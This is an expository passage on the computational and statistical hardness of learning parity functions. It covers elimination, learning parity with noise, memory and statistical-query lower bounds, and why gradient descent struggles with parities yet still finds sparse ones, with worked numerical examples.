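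A learner could rerun elimination on fresh batches until it finds one without errors. For n = 50 and η = 0.1, about one in 190 batches of 50 examples is clean, so this is practical. But with n = 10,000 and only 1% of the labels wrong, fewer than one in 10^43 batches is clean.

The examples still identify S when the labels are noisy. The true set has an expected correlation of 1 − 2η with the labels and every other set has 0, so a learner can compute the correlation for every set and pick the highest. For n = 50 and k = 3, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that 182 examples suffice for 99% confidence at η = 0.1, and 2,898 at η = 0.4. The number grows as 1/(1 − 2η)² but still only logarithmically with the number of candidate sets. Exhaustive search therefore still works with noisy labels, and it takes about n^k steps.

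### Learning parity with noise

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of recovering an arbitrary hidden set from noisy labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) describes the classic algorithm. It uses far more examples than necessary so that it can isolate each unknown by adding only a few of them. At a noise rate of η = 0.1, a sum of four examples keeps a correlation of 0.41, about 100 times that of a sum of 25.

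The algorithm splits each input into *a* blocks of *b* bits, so that *n* = *ab*. It groups the examples by their last block and, within each group, adds one example to each of the others modulo 2, which turns their last blocks into zeros. It repeats this with each preceding block until only the first is left. Each remaining example is a sum of 2^(*a*−1) original ones, and some have the form 1000…0. The label of such a sum is a noisy indication of whether position 1 belongs to *S*, and the majority label over many such sums determines the answer. The algorithm tests the other positions the same way.

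Each round uses up as many as 2^b examples, one for each possible value of the block. Each additional block makes b smaller but doubles the number of examples in each sum. Setting the number of blocks, a, to half of log₂ n balances these effects, giving b = 2n/log₂ n and sums of about √n/2 examples. The algorithm then needs 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and steps in total, where O(·) hides a constant factor. This is less than the 2^n steps of a full search, but only by a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

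*Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) reports that nobody has found a faster algorithm than this or proved that none exists.

### The sparse problem with noise

If S has only k positions, exhaustive search takes time n^k, far less than the general algorithm, and the aim is to lower the exponent. Gregory Valiant's algorithm does this by turning the search for correlated sets into the multiplication of large matrices. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) gives its running time as about n^(0.8k), times a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), so the exponent is the same at every noise rate below 1/2. An algorithm from 2011 is faster at low noise. Its exponent is about (1 + 4η²)k/2, which is 0.52k at η = 0.1 and rises towards k as η approaches 1/2.

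The 0.8 comes from matrix multiplication. Valiant's exponent is ωk/3, where multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^ω steps, and the best known ω was about 2.37 for many years. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI-generated proofs settled its value. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an October proof that ω is at most 9/4 and a November proof that it is no smaller. The new value lowers Valiant's running time to about n^(0.75k), and faster matrix multiplication can't improve this method any further.

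All of these running times are proven upper limits, because an algorithm achieves them. The lower limit is a conjecture that no algorithm solves the noisy sparse problem in time n^(o(k)). Under this conjecture, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k, written n^(Ω(k)). *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) restates the conjecture and still names Valiant's algorithm as the best known. It also notes that the conjecture requires noise, since elimination refutes it for perfect labels.

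The main evidence for the conjecture is that decades of work have improved only the constant in front of k. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* also cites reductions that would turn a fast algorithm into similarly fast algorithms for learning k-juntas, decision trees and other standard classes under uniform inputs. Proving the conjecture for k that grows with n would prove P ≠ NP, because a candidate set is easy to check against the data.

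Conjectures of this type can fail. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which theorists had assumed for years. It says that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a subexponential algorithm with a computer-checked proof. Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis lost their support, including an n^(Ω(k)) bound for learning k-juntas under arbitrary input distributions. The conjecture about noisy sparse parity still stands because it is a separate assumption about random examples. The refutation did not change practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables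 and clauses.

*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) and *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) give new algorithms for a different noisy parity problem, which many papers call sparse LPN and which is easy to confuse with k-sparse parity. In sparse LPN, each example involves only k positions, while the hidden set can be large. In k-sparse parity, the hidden set is small and the examples are ordinary random strings.

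### Secret keys from noisy parities

Cryptographers want problems that are hard for an attacker but easy for someone with a key, and LPN fits well. Suppose two people share a secret set S. To send one bit, the sender draws a random string, computes its parity on S, adds the message bit modulo 2, flips the result with probability η, and sends it along with the string. The receiver knows S and can subtract the parity. Sending the same bit several times and taking the majority makes an error unlikely. An eavesdropper who has learned some of the messages has only noisy parity examples from which to find S.

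The security of such schemes depends on the conjectured hardness of LPN, usually with a dense secret. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* reports that researchers widely expect LPN to be hard even at noise rates as low as 1/√n. At that rate, it would take about e^(√n) attempts to draw a batch of n examples with no noisy labels.

### What a learner can do with little memory

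The problem is provably hard for learners with limited memory, even without noise or an unproved assumption. Elimination has to store its equations, which takes about (n + 1)² bits according to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017). A learner with less memory can keep a single candidate set, test it on new examples, and move to the next candidate at the first mismatch. For n = 50 and k = 3, this takes about 20,000 examples on average. A learner that can store 21 examples, or 1,071 bits, needs only those 21.

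Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for arbitrary parities. Any algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples exponential in n, however much computing time it has. Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager had conjectured such a result, but before Raz no one had proved a non-trivial bound of this kind for any learning problem. The result also means that the encryption scheme above works without noise. With an n-bit key, the scheme is provably secure for up to exponentially many uses against any attacker with less than n²/25 bits of memory.

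Raz's learner sees each example once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends the quadratic memory requirement to learners that go through the same examples any fixed number of times.

Kol, Raz and Tal extended the result to sparse parities. They proved that if k grows faster than log n / log log n, a learner needs either memory that grows faster than n or more examples than any fixed power of n. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) lists the consequences, which include the same kind of hardness for juntas of logarithmic size. No such theorem is possible for fixed k, because a learner can test one candidate at a time with very little memory and only about n^k examples.

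Memory does not limit the networks in the experiments. A student with 1,000 hidden units and 40 inputs has 40,000 first-layer weights, while n²/25 is only 64 bits. How an algorithm uses its examples is more relevant. Elimination adds examples to one another, whereas gradient descent computes a quantity from each example separately and then averages the results. Feldman and Ghazi call elimination the best-known algorithm that needs access to many examples at once in *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017).

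## Why do gradients say so little about the hidden bits?

Gradient descent reduces each batch of examples to a list of averages. Each average depends on the hidden set S through a single Walsh coefficient, and because parities are orthonormal, that coefficient is close to 0 for nearly every possible S. This is the main reason gradient training needs far more than the few dozen examples that identify S in principle. The limits that theorists derive from this fact depend on assumptions about the precision of the gradients, the choice of target or the starting weights, and some no longer hold when those assumptions change.

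### Learning from averages alone

In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced a model of learning in which the learner never sees an example. Instead it makes statistical queries (SQs). It chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number v that satisfies

|v − E[φ(x, y)]| ≤ τ

The value v can have any error up to τ, called the tolerance, and lower-bound proofs assume the least helpful v. One example of a query is y·x₁. Its exact answer is the correlation between the label and the first input bit, which is 0 for every parity with k ≥ 2.

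A learner with ordinary examples can answer such queries itself by averaging. Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, says this takes about 1/τ² examples per query, so a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a batch of about 400. Most standard methods in machine learning, including most approaches to convex optimization, work with queries of this kind. Feldman names only one problem, solving linear equations over a finite field, for which SQ algorithms are known to do much worse than other algorithms. Noiseless parity is a problem of that type, and Gaussian elimination solves it but needs access to individual examples.

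### Each entry of a gradient is a query

Consider the two-layer student with the correlation loss −y·f(x). The derivative of the population loss with respect to the weight from input i to hidden unit j is

−u_j · E[y · x_i · 1(w_j·x + b_j > 0)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Apart from the factor u_j, this is the average of a function of one example, with values between −1 and 1. The square loss and the hinge loss also give averages of one-example functions, though their size may need rescaling. A student with 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has 50,000 first-layer weights, so one gradient step makes 50,000 queries at once.

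Estimating all of these queries from a batch of B examples gives an error of roughly 1/√B, and numerical rounding adds more. Barak and colleagues therefore treat gradient descent with imprecise gradients as essentially an SQ algorithm. The match is imperfect because sampling errors are random, whereas the SQ model allows errors chosen to mislead the learner.

### How many sets one query can test

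Any query can be split into a part that ignores the label and a part that uses it. Since y is +1 or −1,

φ(x, y) = c(x) + y·g(x)

where c(x) is half the sum of φ(x, +1) and φ(x, −1), and g(x) is half their difference. If the label is χ_S(x), taking the average gives

E[φ(x, y)] = E[c(x)] + ĝ(S)

The first term is the same for every target, so the learner can gain information about S only from ĝ(S), the Walsh coefficient of g on S.

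Now suppose the answer to a query is simply E[c(x)]. This is a valid answer for every set whose coefficient is at most τ in absolute value, so it rules out only the sets with larger coefficients. The function g takes values between −1 and 1, so by Bessel's inequality at most 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient larger than τ. After q such answers, at least C(n,k) − q/τ² sets remain possible, and identifying S requires

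q ≥ τ² · (C(n,k) − 1)

For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 candidates. With τ = 0.05, each query can rule out at most 400 of them, so the learner needs at least 49 queries.

The argument also applies when S is chosen at random. A learner that makes 10 queries can test at most 4,000 of the 19,600 sets, so there is at least a 79% chance that all the answers it receives could be the same as if the labels were coin flips.

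The tolerance matters as much as the number of candidates. A query takes about 1/τ² examples, so the inequality implies that the number of queries times the number of examples per query must be at least about C(n,k). At τ = 1/140, which corresponds to a batch of 19,600, the bound falls to a single query. C(n,k) queries are enough at any tolerance below 1/2, because a learner can query y·χ_T(x) for every candidate set T, and the average is 1 for T = S and 0 otherwise. At a constant tolerance, the number of queries needed therefore grows like n^k for fixed k.

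The next table gives the smallest number of queries that the bound allows at τ = 0.05, for a sparse and a dense parity.

| n | Candidates for k = 3 | Queries for k = 3 | Candidates for k = n/2 | Queries for k = n/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19,600 | 49 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 405 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 200 | 1,313,400 | 3,284 | 9.1 × 10^58 | 2.3 × 10^56 |

For fixed k, the number of queries grows polynomially in n with exponent k, so when k = 3, doubling n multiplies it by about 8. The growth is exponential only for dense parities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the classical result that an SQ learner for arbitrary parities needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

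The small numbers in the third column show why the bound shouldn't be read too literally. A student with 1,000 hidden units and 50 inputs makes 50,000 queries in its first step, about a thousand times the 49 that the bound requires, so the bound rules out nothing for a problem of that size. It is useful because it shows how the work must grow with n, whatever the architecture.

Gradient training can come close to this rate. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a two-layer network whose width depends on k but not on n, trained with sign SGD. This method moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates, or leaves it alone if the gradient is below a threshold. The paper's proof gives the figure of about n^(k−1) examples mentioned earlier. Each example contributes n gradient entries per hidden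 unit, so the total is about n^k scalar queries, which matches the lower limit.

### The SQ dimension, and noisy labels

In 1994 Blum, Furst, Kearns and three colleagues extended the counting argument to other classes of functions. The SQ dimension of a class is, roughly, the largest number of nearly uncorrelated functions in it. According to Feldman, when the input distribution is fixed, this dimension determines, up to polynomial factors, how hard it is for an SQ algorithm to do noticeably better than guessing. The k-sparse parities on n bits are exactly uncorrelated, so their SQ dimension is at least C(n,k). A class with only one function has dimension 1, and an SQ learner can output that function without making any queries.

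The split into c and g also explains why Kearns proposed the model. If each label is wrong with probability η, the average becomes

E[c(x)] + (1 − 2η)·ĝ(S)

Random label noise shrinks the informative term by a constant factor, and a learner can compensate by using a smaller tolerance. Kearns showed how to convert any SQ algorithm this way into one that tolerates such noise. An efficient SQ algorithm for arbitrary parities would therefore also solve learning parity with noise, for which nobody has an efficient algorithm.

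### How much the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied the same idea to the gradient directly. Let H be a collection of candidate targets, and let F_h(w) be the population loss at weights w when the target is h. Draw h at random from H and measure how far the gradient typically lies from its average over all the targets:

Var = E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′[∇F_h′(w)]‖²

If this is small, the gradient is nearly the same whichever target produced the labels. Their theorem says that if the functions in H are orthogonal and have length at most 1, then

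Var ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here |H| is the number of targets and G(w)² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The theorem holds for the square loss and, when the targets take values ±1, for common classification losses such as the hinge loss.

The proof takes a few lines for the square loss, written as ½(f(x) − h(x))². Its population gradient is

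∇F_h(w) = E[f(x)·∇f(x)] − E[h(x)·∇f(x)]

The first term doesn't involve the target. The j-th entry of the second term is the inner product ⟨h, g_j⟩, where g_j(x) is the j-th entry of ∇f(x), the derivative of the output with respect to the j-th weight. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of these inner products over all h in H sum to at most E[g_j²]. Their average over H is therefore at most E[g_j²]/|H|, and adding up the entries gives a bound of G²/|H|. This bounds the gradient's mean squared distance from the first term, and its mean squared distance from the average gradient is no larger.

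For n = 50 and k = 3, the target-dependent part of the gradient has a typical length of at most G/√19,600 = G/140. With the correlation loss, a single example's gradient has a typical length of G, so the sampling error for a batch of B examples is about G/√B. Over the whole gradient, the signal can exceed this noise only if the batch has more than about 19,600 examples. With smaller batches, the signal has to accumulate over many steps.

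The theorem depends on the network's depth and width only through G, so a larger network doesn't make the gradient more informative relative to the gradient's size. For random dense parities, |H| is 2^n and the typical length falls to G/2^(n/2). At n = 50 that is about 3 × 10^(−8) times G, which is below the relative rounding error of ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this on random parities in which each position was relevant with probability 1/2. They used the hinge loss and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, ten times as wide as the input was long, although 1.5 times would have been enough to represent any of the targets. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and near n = 30 the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. At that length, there are about a billion candidate sets of relevant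 positions. Barak and colleagues succeeded on 30-bit inputs with k up to 4, where there are at most 27,405 candidate sets, so input length alone doesn't explain the failure.

### From one gradient to a whole training run

The variance theorem applies at any weights chosen independently of S, such as random starting weights. Later weights depend on S through the earlier gradients, so a bound on a whole training run needs another step. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) restates a result of Shamir's that provides that step.

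Suppose the variance is at most δ³ at every w, and the learner receives gradients with an error of up to δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, at any given w the true gradient differs from the average gradient by more than δ for at most a fraction δ³/δ² = δ of the targets. For all other targets, the learner can be given the average gradient, which doesn't depend on the target. Over T steps, at most a fraction Tδ of the targets ever require a different response. So for at least half of the targets, the learner's output doesn't depend on the target during the first 1/(2δ) steps.

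With G = 1 and a random dense parity on 100 bits, the variance is at most 2^(−100) and δ is about 10^(−10). If the gradients have errors of that size, training can run for about five billion steps without learning anything about the hidden bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, δ is 0.037, and the guarantee covers only 13 steps. The theorem therefore provides strong evidence about dense parities but almost none about the small sparse ones used in most experiments.

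### What precise gradients make possible

These arguments depend on the averages being estimated with some error, because a single exact average can identify S. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets. Let g be the sum of their parities, with the j-th parity weighted by j/19,600². These weights are small enough to keep g between −1 and 1. The average of y·g(x) is then exactly the weight on the parity of S, which identifies S. But neighbouring weights differ by only about 2.6 × 10^(−9), so estimating the average accurately enough to distinguish them would take about 10^13 examples.

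Small batches offer a more practical way around the limit. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can solve any learning problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, with almost the same accuracy. They construct a network of polynomial size whose starting weights don't depend on the target. The starting weights make the network act as a computer that stores incoming examples in its weights and processes them, so it can learn parities by Gaussian elimination. The construction tolerates a small amount of noise in the weights.

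For large batches with noisy gradients, Abbe and Sandon proved the opposite. They use a quantity called cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently from the same distribution. For random k-sparse parities it is 1/C(n,k), because two parities have correlation 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. With batches of B examples and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each step, they show that

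accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/B + 1/C(n,k))^(1/4)

J is the sum, over all steps, of the learning rate times the length of the average gradient that the same network would have if its labels were coin flips. If the network, the number of steps and the other settings are polynomial in n, J is polynomial too. For B = 1 the last factor is at least 1, so the bound allows any accuracy, as it must if SGD can emulate other algorithms. For very large B the factor depends on the number of targets. Therefore, gradient descent with polynomial resources and noise no smaller than an inverse polynomial in n learns random k-sparse parities if k is constant and fails if k grows with n, up to n/2.

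The noise in this theorem is in the gradients, unlike the label noise that defeats elimination. For dense parities, exponentially small gradient noise is enough to cause the failure. Label noise at such a low rate would almost never flip a label, so elimination would still work. Abbe and Sandon conclude that the difficulty comes from averaging the examples.

Batch training can be as powerful as single-example SGD if the arithmetic is precise enough. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) analyzes SGD with batch size B. It clips each gradient entry to the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. If B·ρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learner that uses examples, whatever the batch size. If B is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than an SQ algorithm. The first threshold depends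 on B·ρ because replacing one example in a batch changes an average by about 1/B, and coarser rounding can erase that change.

A batch of 128 needs ρ < 1/1,024, or about 11 bits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit training comfortably meets that condition, so the SQ bounds don't strictly apply to it. But the emulation results also require a special network, whose hand-designed starting weights encode a program. They give no reason to think that a standard network with random weights would learn elimination. Shoshani and Shamir describe the required architecture and initialization as "sufficiently contrived". The results do rule out a general theorem that SGD fails on parities for every network, so a valid lower bound for SGD must restrict the architecture, the starting weights or the precision.

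### Hardness for one fixed parity

The SQ bound and the variance theorem concern a collection of targets, so an algorithm could still do very well on one particular parity. For ordinary networks, symmetry mostly rules this out, because every set of size k is equally hard and a result about random sets therefore applies to each fixed set. This argument needs many sets of size k, but the full parity (k = n) has only one. The variance theorem then gives a bound of G²/1 and the SQ dimension is 1, yet gradient descent struggles with the full parity in practice.

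Shoshani and Shamir address this case by studying the gradient for a single fixed S. In the formula for the gradient above, multiplying the label χ_S(x) by x_i removes position i from S if it was there and adds it otherwise. Each entry is therefore, up to the factor u_j, a Walsh coefficient of the threshold function 1(w·x + b > 0) on a set almost equal to S. They prove that for Gaussian weights w and b = 0, the average squared coefficient on a set of size k ≥ 2 is below

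6·exp(−k/4)

The proof starts by writing the square as an average over two independent inputs x and x′. For Gaussian w, the probability that w·x and w·x′ are both positive depends only on the angle between x and x′, which is determined by x·x′/n. The proof then expands this probability in powers of x·x′/n. The products x_i·x′_i are independent random signs, and a power below k can't contain all k of the relevant ones, so these terms average to 0 by the orthogonality argument. The remaining terms are exponentially small in k.

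So the gradient is tiny at almost all Gaussian weights, but not everywhere. If w has equal weights on S and zeros elsewhere, the coefficient can be as large as an inverse power of k. To show that training is unlikely to drift into such a region, Shoshani and Shamir compare the real training run with an artificial one that replaces every gradient shorter than exp(−k/18) with 0. Because each step also adds Gaussian noise, the two runs are statistically almost indistinguishable. The artificial run is a random walk until it reaches a region with a large gradient, and these regions are so small that a random walk is unlikely to reach one in a moderate number of steps. A random walk doesn't learn the parity, so the real run almost certainly doesn't either.

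Gaussian noise replaces the adversarial errors of the SQ model here, so the theorem answers that objection too. But it applies only to parities with many relevant bits. For width r, noise level σ and T steps, it requires

k ≥ 72 · max{ln(6rnσ), ln(5rnσ²(T + 1))}

With n = 1,000, a width of 100, σ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the theorem applies only when k is at least 780, so it doesn't cover cases such as k = 3.

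Shoshani and Shamir also prove a similar result for a single ReLU unit with the square loss. The question remains open for the square loss with a full hidden layer and for ordinary SGD. The proof requires noise that is equally strong in every direction, but the noise in SGD comes from sampling and depends on the current weights. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for SGD on a very broad class of architectures.

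### Almost-full parities and the starting weights

The number of candidate sets doesn't determine how hard a parity is for a network to learn. For n = 50, there are 19,600 sets of size 3 and 19,600 of size 47, because choosing 47 positions is the same as leaving out 3. The SQ bound is therefore the same for both. *Learning High-Degree Parities* showed in 2024 that whether a network learns an almost-full parity, which leaves out only a fixed number of positions, depends on the starting weights.

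Suppose the first-layer weights are random signs, all biases are 0, n is even, and the target is the full parity. Training changes only the output weights, which start at 0. With the correlation loss, the first gradient step sets each output weight to the learning rate η times the correlation between that unit's value and the label. Substituting w_i·x_i for x_i, which leaves the uniform measure unchanged, gives

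E[χ(x)·[w·x]₊] = χ(w)·Δ, where Δ = E[χ(x)·[x₁ + … + x_n]₊]

where χ is the full parity. Every unit therefore has a correlation of +Δ or −Δ with the label, depending on the parity of its own signs. The size of Δ is about 0.4/√n, or 0.057 for n = 50. That is much larger than an exponentially small quantity, because the sum of n signs determines their parity, so the terms in the average don't cancel completely.

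After one step, the network's output is η·Δ times the sum of χ(w_j)·[w_j·x]₊ over the r hidden units. The same substitution with w and x exchanged shows that each term has an average of χ(x)·Δ over random w_j. For a wide enough network, the output is therefore close to

η · r · Δ² · χ(x)

which has the sign of the correct label. The hidden units must be numerous enough for random fluctuations to average out. On the order of n⁴ units suffice for the ReLU, and on the order of n² for a version that stops rising at 5.

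With suitable biases, the proof extends to parities that leave out a fixed number of positions. If three positions are missing, the guarantee requires a network with about n⁸ units. This is polynomial in n, so it counts as efficient in theory, but it is far from practical.

With Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss provably fails for every k of at least n/2, because w·x no longer determines the parity of x and the positive and negative contributions cancel almost perfectly. For a threshold unit on 101 bits with random-sign weights, the coefficient on the full parity always has size 0.040. With Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir's bound puts its typical size below 0.00001, several thousand times smaller.

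Abbe and colleagues tested how much the result depends on random signs by adding Gaussian noise to them. The full parity remains learnable with the hinge loss if the noise's standard deviation is at most a constant divided by n. If the standard deviation is a sufficiently large constant, the hidden layer's initial gradient again becomes exponentially small. They leave open what happens between these ranges. They define the gradient alignment as the average squared distance between the gradient for the true labels and the gradient for coin-flip labels. If the gradient alignment is exponentially small at Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss fails on that target. Unlike the SQ dimension, this measure applies to a single function and takes the network into account.

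### Targets that are nearly pairwise independent

Takhanov derives a similar bound from a condition weaker than orthogonality, which suggests that uninformative gradients are not peculiar to parities. The condition is pairwise independence, which means that the labels of a randomly drawn target on any two different inputs are independent and follow the same fixed distribution. Random dense parities nearly satisfy it. The input of all +1s always has the label +1, but the labels of any two other inputs are independent fair coin flips.

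Up to factors that depend on the network and the loss, Takhanov bounds the variance of each gradient entry by

ε + √P

where ε measures the departure from pairwise independence and P is the probability that two independently drawn inputs coincide. For uniform inputs P is 2^(−n), so for dense parities the bound shrinks like 2^(−n/2). The orthogonality argument gives the smaller value 2^(−n), so the new result is weaker for parities but covers many more classes.

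One of these is learning with errors, the problem behind several recent encryption standards. Each label is the sum of the inputs multiplied by secret coefficients, plus noise, modulo a prime q. With q = 2 and no noise, this is the parity problem. For sizes typical in cryptography, with n about 544 and q about 1,000, the bound contains a factor of roughly 10^(−800), so training a network directly on uniform inputs is hopeless as an attack.

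The bound becomes much looser if the inputs come from a smaller range, because two inputs are then more likely to coincide. A looser bound allows learning but doesn't guarantee it. However, Takhanov cites an earlier attack with n = 50 in which networks recovered the whole secret when the inputs covered 40% of the possible range, but only about 80% of the secret when the inputs covered 65%. Those secrets were sparse, which also makes the task easier. Biased or structured inputs help with parities too, as a later section explains.

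### Flat saddles instead of bad minima

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that uninformative gradients caused the training failures in their experiments. When training fails, people often suspect instead that the network is stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, September 2026) gives an example in which bad minima provably aren't the obstacle.

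Tree tensor networks are a simplified relative of neural networks. Each node in the tree combines small vectors from its branches, using a map that is linear in each vector separately, and passes the result up. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) encode the bits 0 and 1, a single node can compute the XOR of two bits, and a tree of n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of all n bits. The model can therefore represent parities, which as a class are intractable for SQ algorithms.

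The loss is the square loss averaged over all inputs. Furman and colleagues prove that for any target the tree can represent, every local minimum is global, provided that no smaller weights produce the same function. If this condition holds at the start of training in continuous time, it holds throughout. Even without it, every imperfect setting of the weights has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

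The difficulty appears at saddle points, where the gradient is 0 but some direction still leads downwards. Take n to be a power of two, with the full parity as the target, and set every entry of every node to 1/2. Each node then outputs (1/2, 1/2) whatever it receives, so the network is completely undecided. Near this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

(distance moved)^(n/2 + 1)

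At an ordinary saddle, the fall is proportional to the square of the distance. For n = 64 the exponent is 33, so halving the distance reduces the largest fall the bound allows by a factor of about 8.6 billion.

The exponent arises because a prediction that ignores even one of the n bits is uncorrelated with the label and can't improve on the undecided output. All n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree must therefore start to respond to their inputs before the loss can fall. If each of them changes slightly, the useful part of the output contains the product of all n/2 changes, which is far smaller than any one of them. The theorem proves that a model can have no bad minima of the kind described and still have regions where the loss is almost perfectly flat. It applies to the full parity on tree tensor networks, not to sparse parities on ordinary networks, and it doesn't give the time gradient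 descent needs to leave the saddle.

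## How do ordinary networks find the hidden bits all the same?

When k is small, gradient descent finds the hidden bits despite flat regions of the loss. Barak and colleagues observed this in a wide range of networks trained on sparse parities with uniform inputs. It works because even an untrained unit's gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and training adds up this difference over many examples.

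### Fifteen networks on small parities

Barak and colleagues tested 15 network designs. Six are two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, each of which applies either the ReLU or the power z^k to its weighted sum. Eight have a single hidden unit whose unusual activation function, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, lets it represent a parity by itself. The last design, the PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs together.

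They trained each design by SGD on fresh examples, with n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights (uniform, Gaussian and random signs) and three losses. All 13,365 combinations passed the test for success, which required at least 5 of 25 trials to reach 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps at one of four learning rates.

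This lenient criterion allows four trials in five to fail, but with large enough batches, nearly all succeeded. Networks with only k hidden units were less robust and needed batches of at least 16. A small transformer also needed batches of at least 16. Barak and colleagues trained it with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

On these small instances, the number of steps grew roughly as

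c · n^(αk)

where c and α are small constants that depend on the architecture. The exponent grows with k, as in the SQ lower bound, although nothing in the starting weights favours functions of few bits. This power law doesn't continue indefinitely. With a constant learning rate, the exponent became worse on longer inputs, so an extrapolation from n = 30 would underestimate the training time.

For almost all designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose quickly to 100%. The exceptions were the networks with 100 or 1,000 units and the activation z^k. Their error fell steadily from the start, and fell faster with more units and larger batches.

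Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits when the labels contain no errors, as was the case here. To test whether the networks had learned to do it, Barak and colleagues flipped labels at random. With n = 50, k = 3 and 100 ReLU units, training still found the relevant bits when 49% of the labels were wrong, though it took much longer. Elimination would fail at a far lower noise rate, which suggests that the networks were not using it.

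### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues found several facts that contradict the idea that SGD wanders at random until it happens to find S, although one would also expect a long plateau followed by a jump from such a search.

If training were a random search that tested one candidate set per step, the most likely finishing time would be the first step, and about 0.7% of runs (6,900 in a million) would finish within the first hundredth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished near the start.

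The training time also depends mostly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches had very similar loss curves, while runs with different starting weights took very different times. In a random search, the finishing time would instead depend on the random choices made during the run.

Finally, Barak and colleagues increased the width to 3 million hidden units for k = 3 and found that the training time levelled off. If the units searched independently, a network with r hidden units would finish about r times sooner than one with a single unit.

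### What one unit's gradient contains

Consider a single ReLU unit with all n weights equal to 1, no bias and an output weight of 1, trained with the correlation loss. Let n be odd. The unit is active when most of the signs are +1, so define h(x) as 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A gradient step changes weight i by the learning rate times

E[χ_S(x) · x_i · h(x)]

Multiplying χ_S(x) by x_i removes i from S if bit i is relevant and adds it otherwise. The average is therefore a Walsh coefficient of h, of degree k − 1 for a relevant bit and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. Since h is symmetric in its inputs, its coefficients depend only on the degree. So the weights on relevant bits all change by one amount and the weights on irrelevant bits all change by another.

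The case n = 5, k = 2, S = {1, 2} can be counted by hand. For the weight on x₁, the average is E[x₂h(x)]. Of the 16 strings with a majority of +1s, 11 have x₂ = +1 and 5 have x₂ = −1, so the average over all 32 strings is (11 − 5)/32 = 3/16. By symmetry, the average for the weight on x₂ is the same.

The average for the irrelevant weight on x₃ is E[x₁x₂x₃h(x)]. The next table groups the 16 active strings by how many of the first three signs are −1.

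| −1s among x₁, x₂, x₃ | Product x₁x₂x₃ | Active strings | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 4 | +4 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 | −9 |
| 2 | +1 | 3 | +3 |

The contributions add up to −2, so the average is −2/32 = −1/16. With learning rate η, one step on the population gradient raises the two relevant weights from 1 to 1 + 3η/16 and lowers the other three to 1 − η/16. The first gradient is therefore enough to identify S, even though a single ReLU unit can't represent the parity.

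Barak and colleagues call the difference in size the Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at S if, in absolute value, its coefficient on S with any one position removed is at least γ larger than its coefficient on S with any one position added. In the example, γ = 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8.

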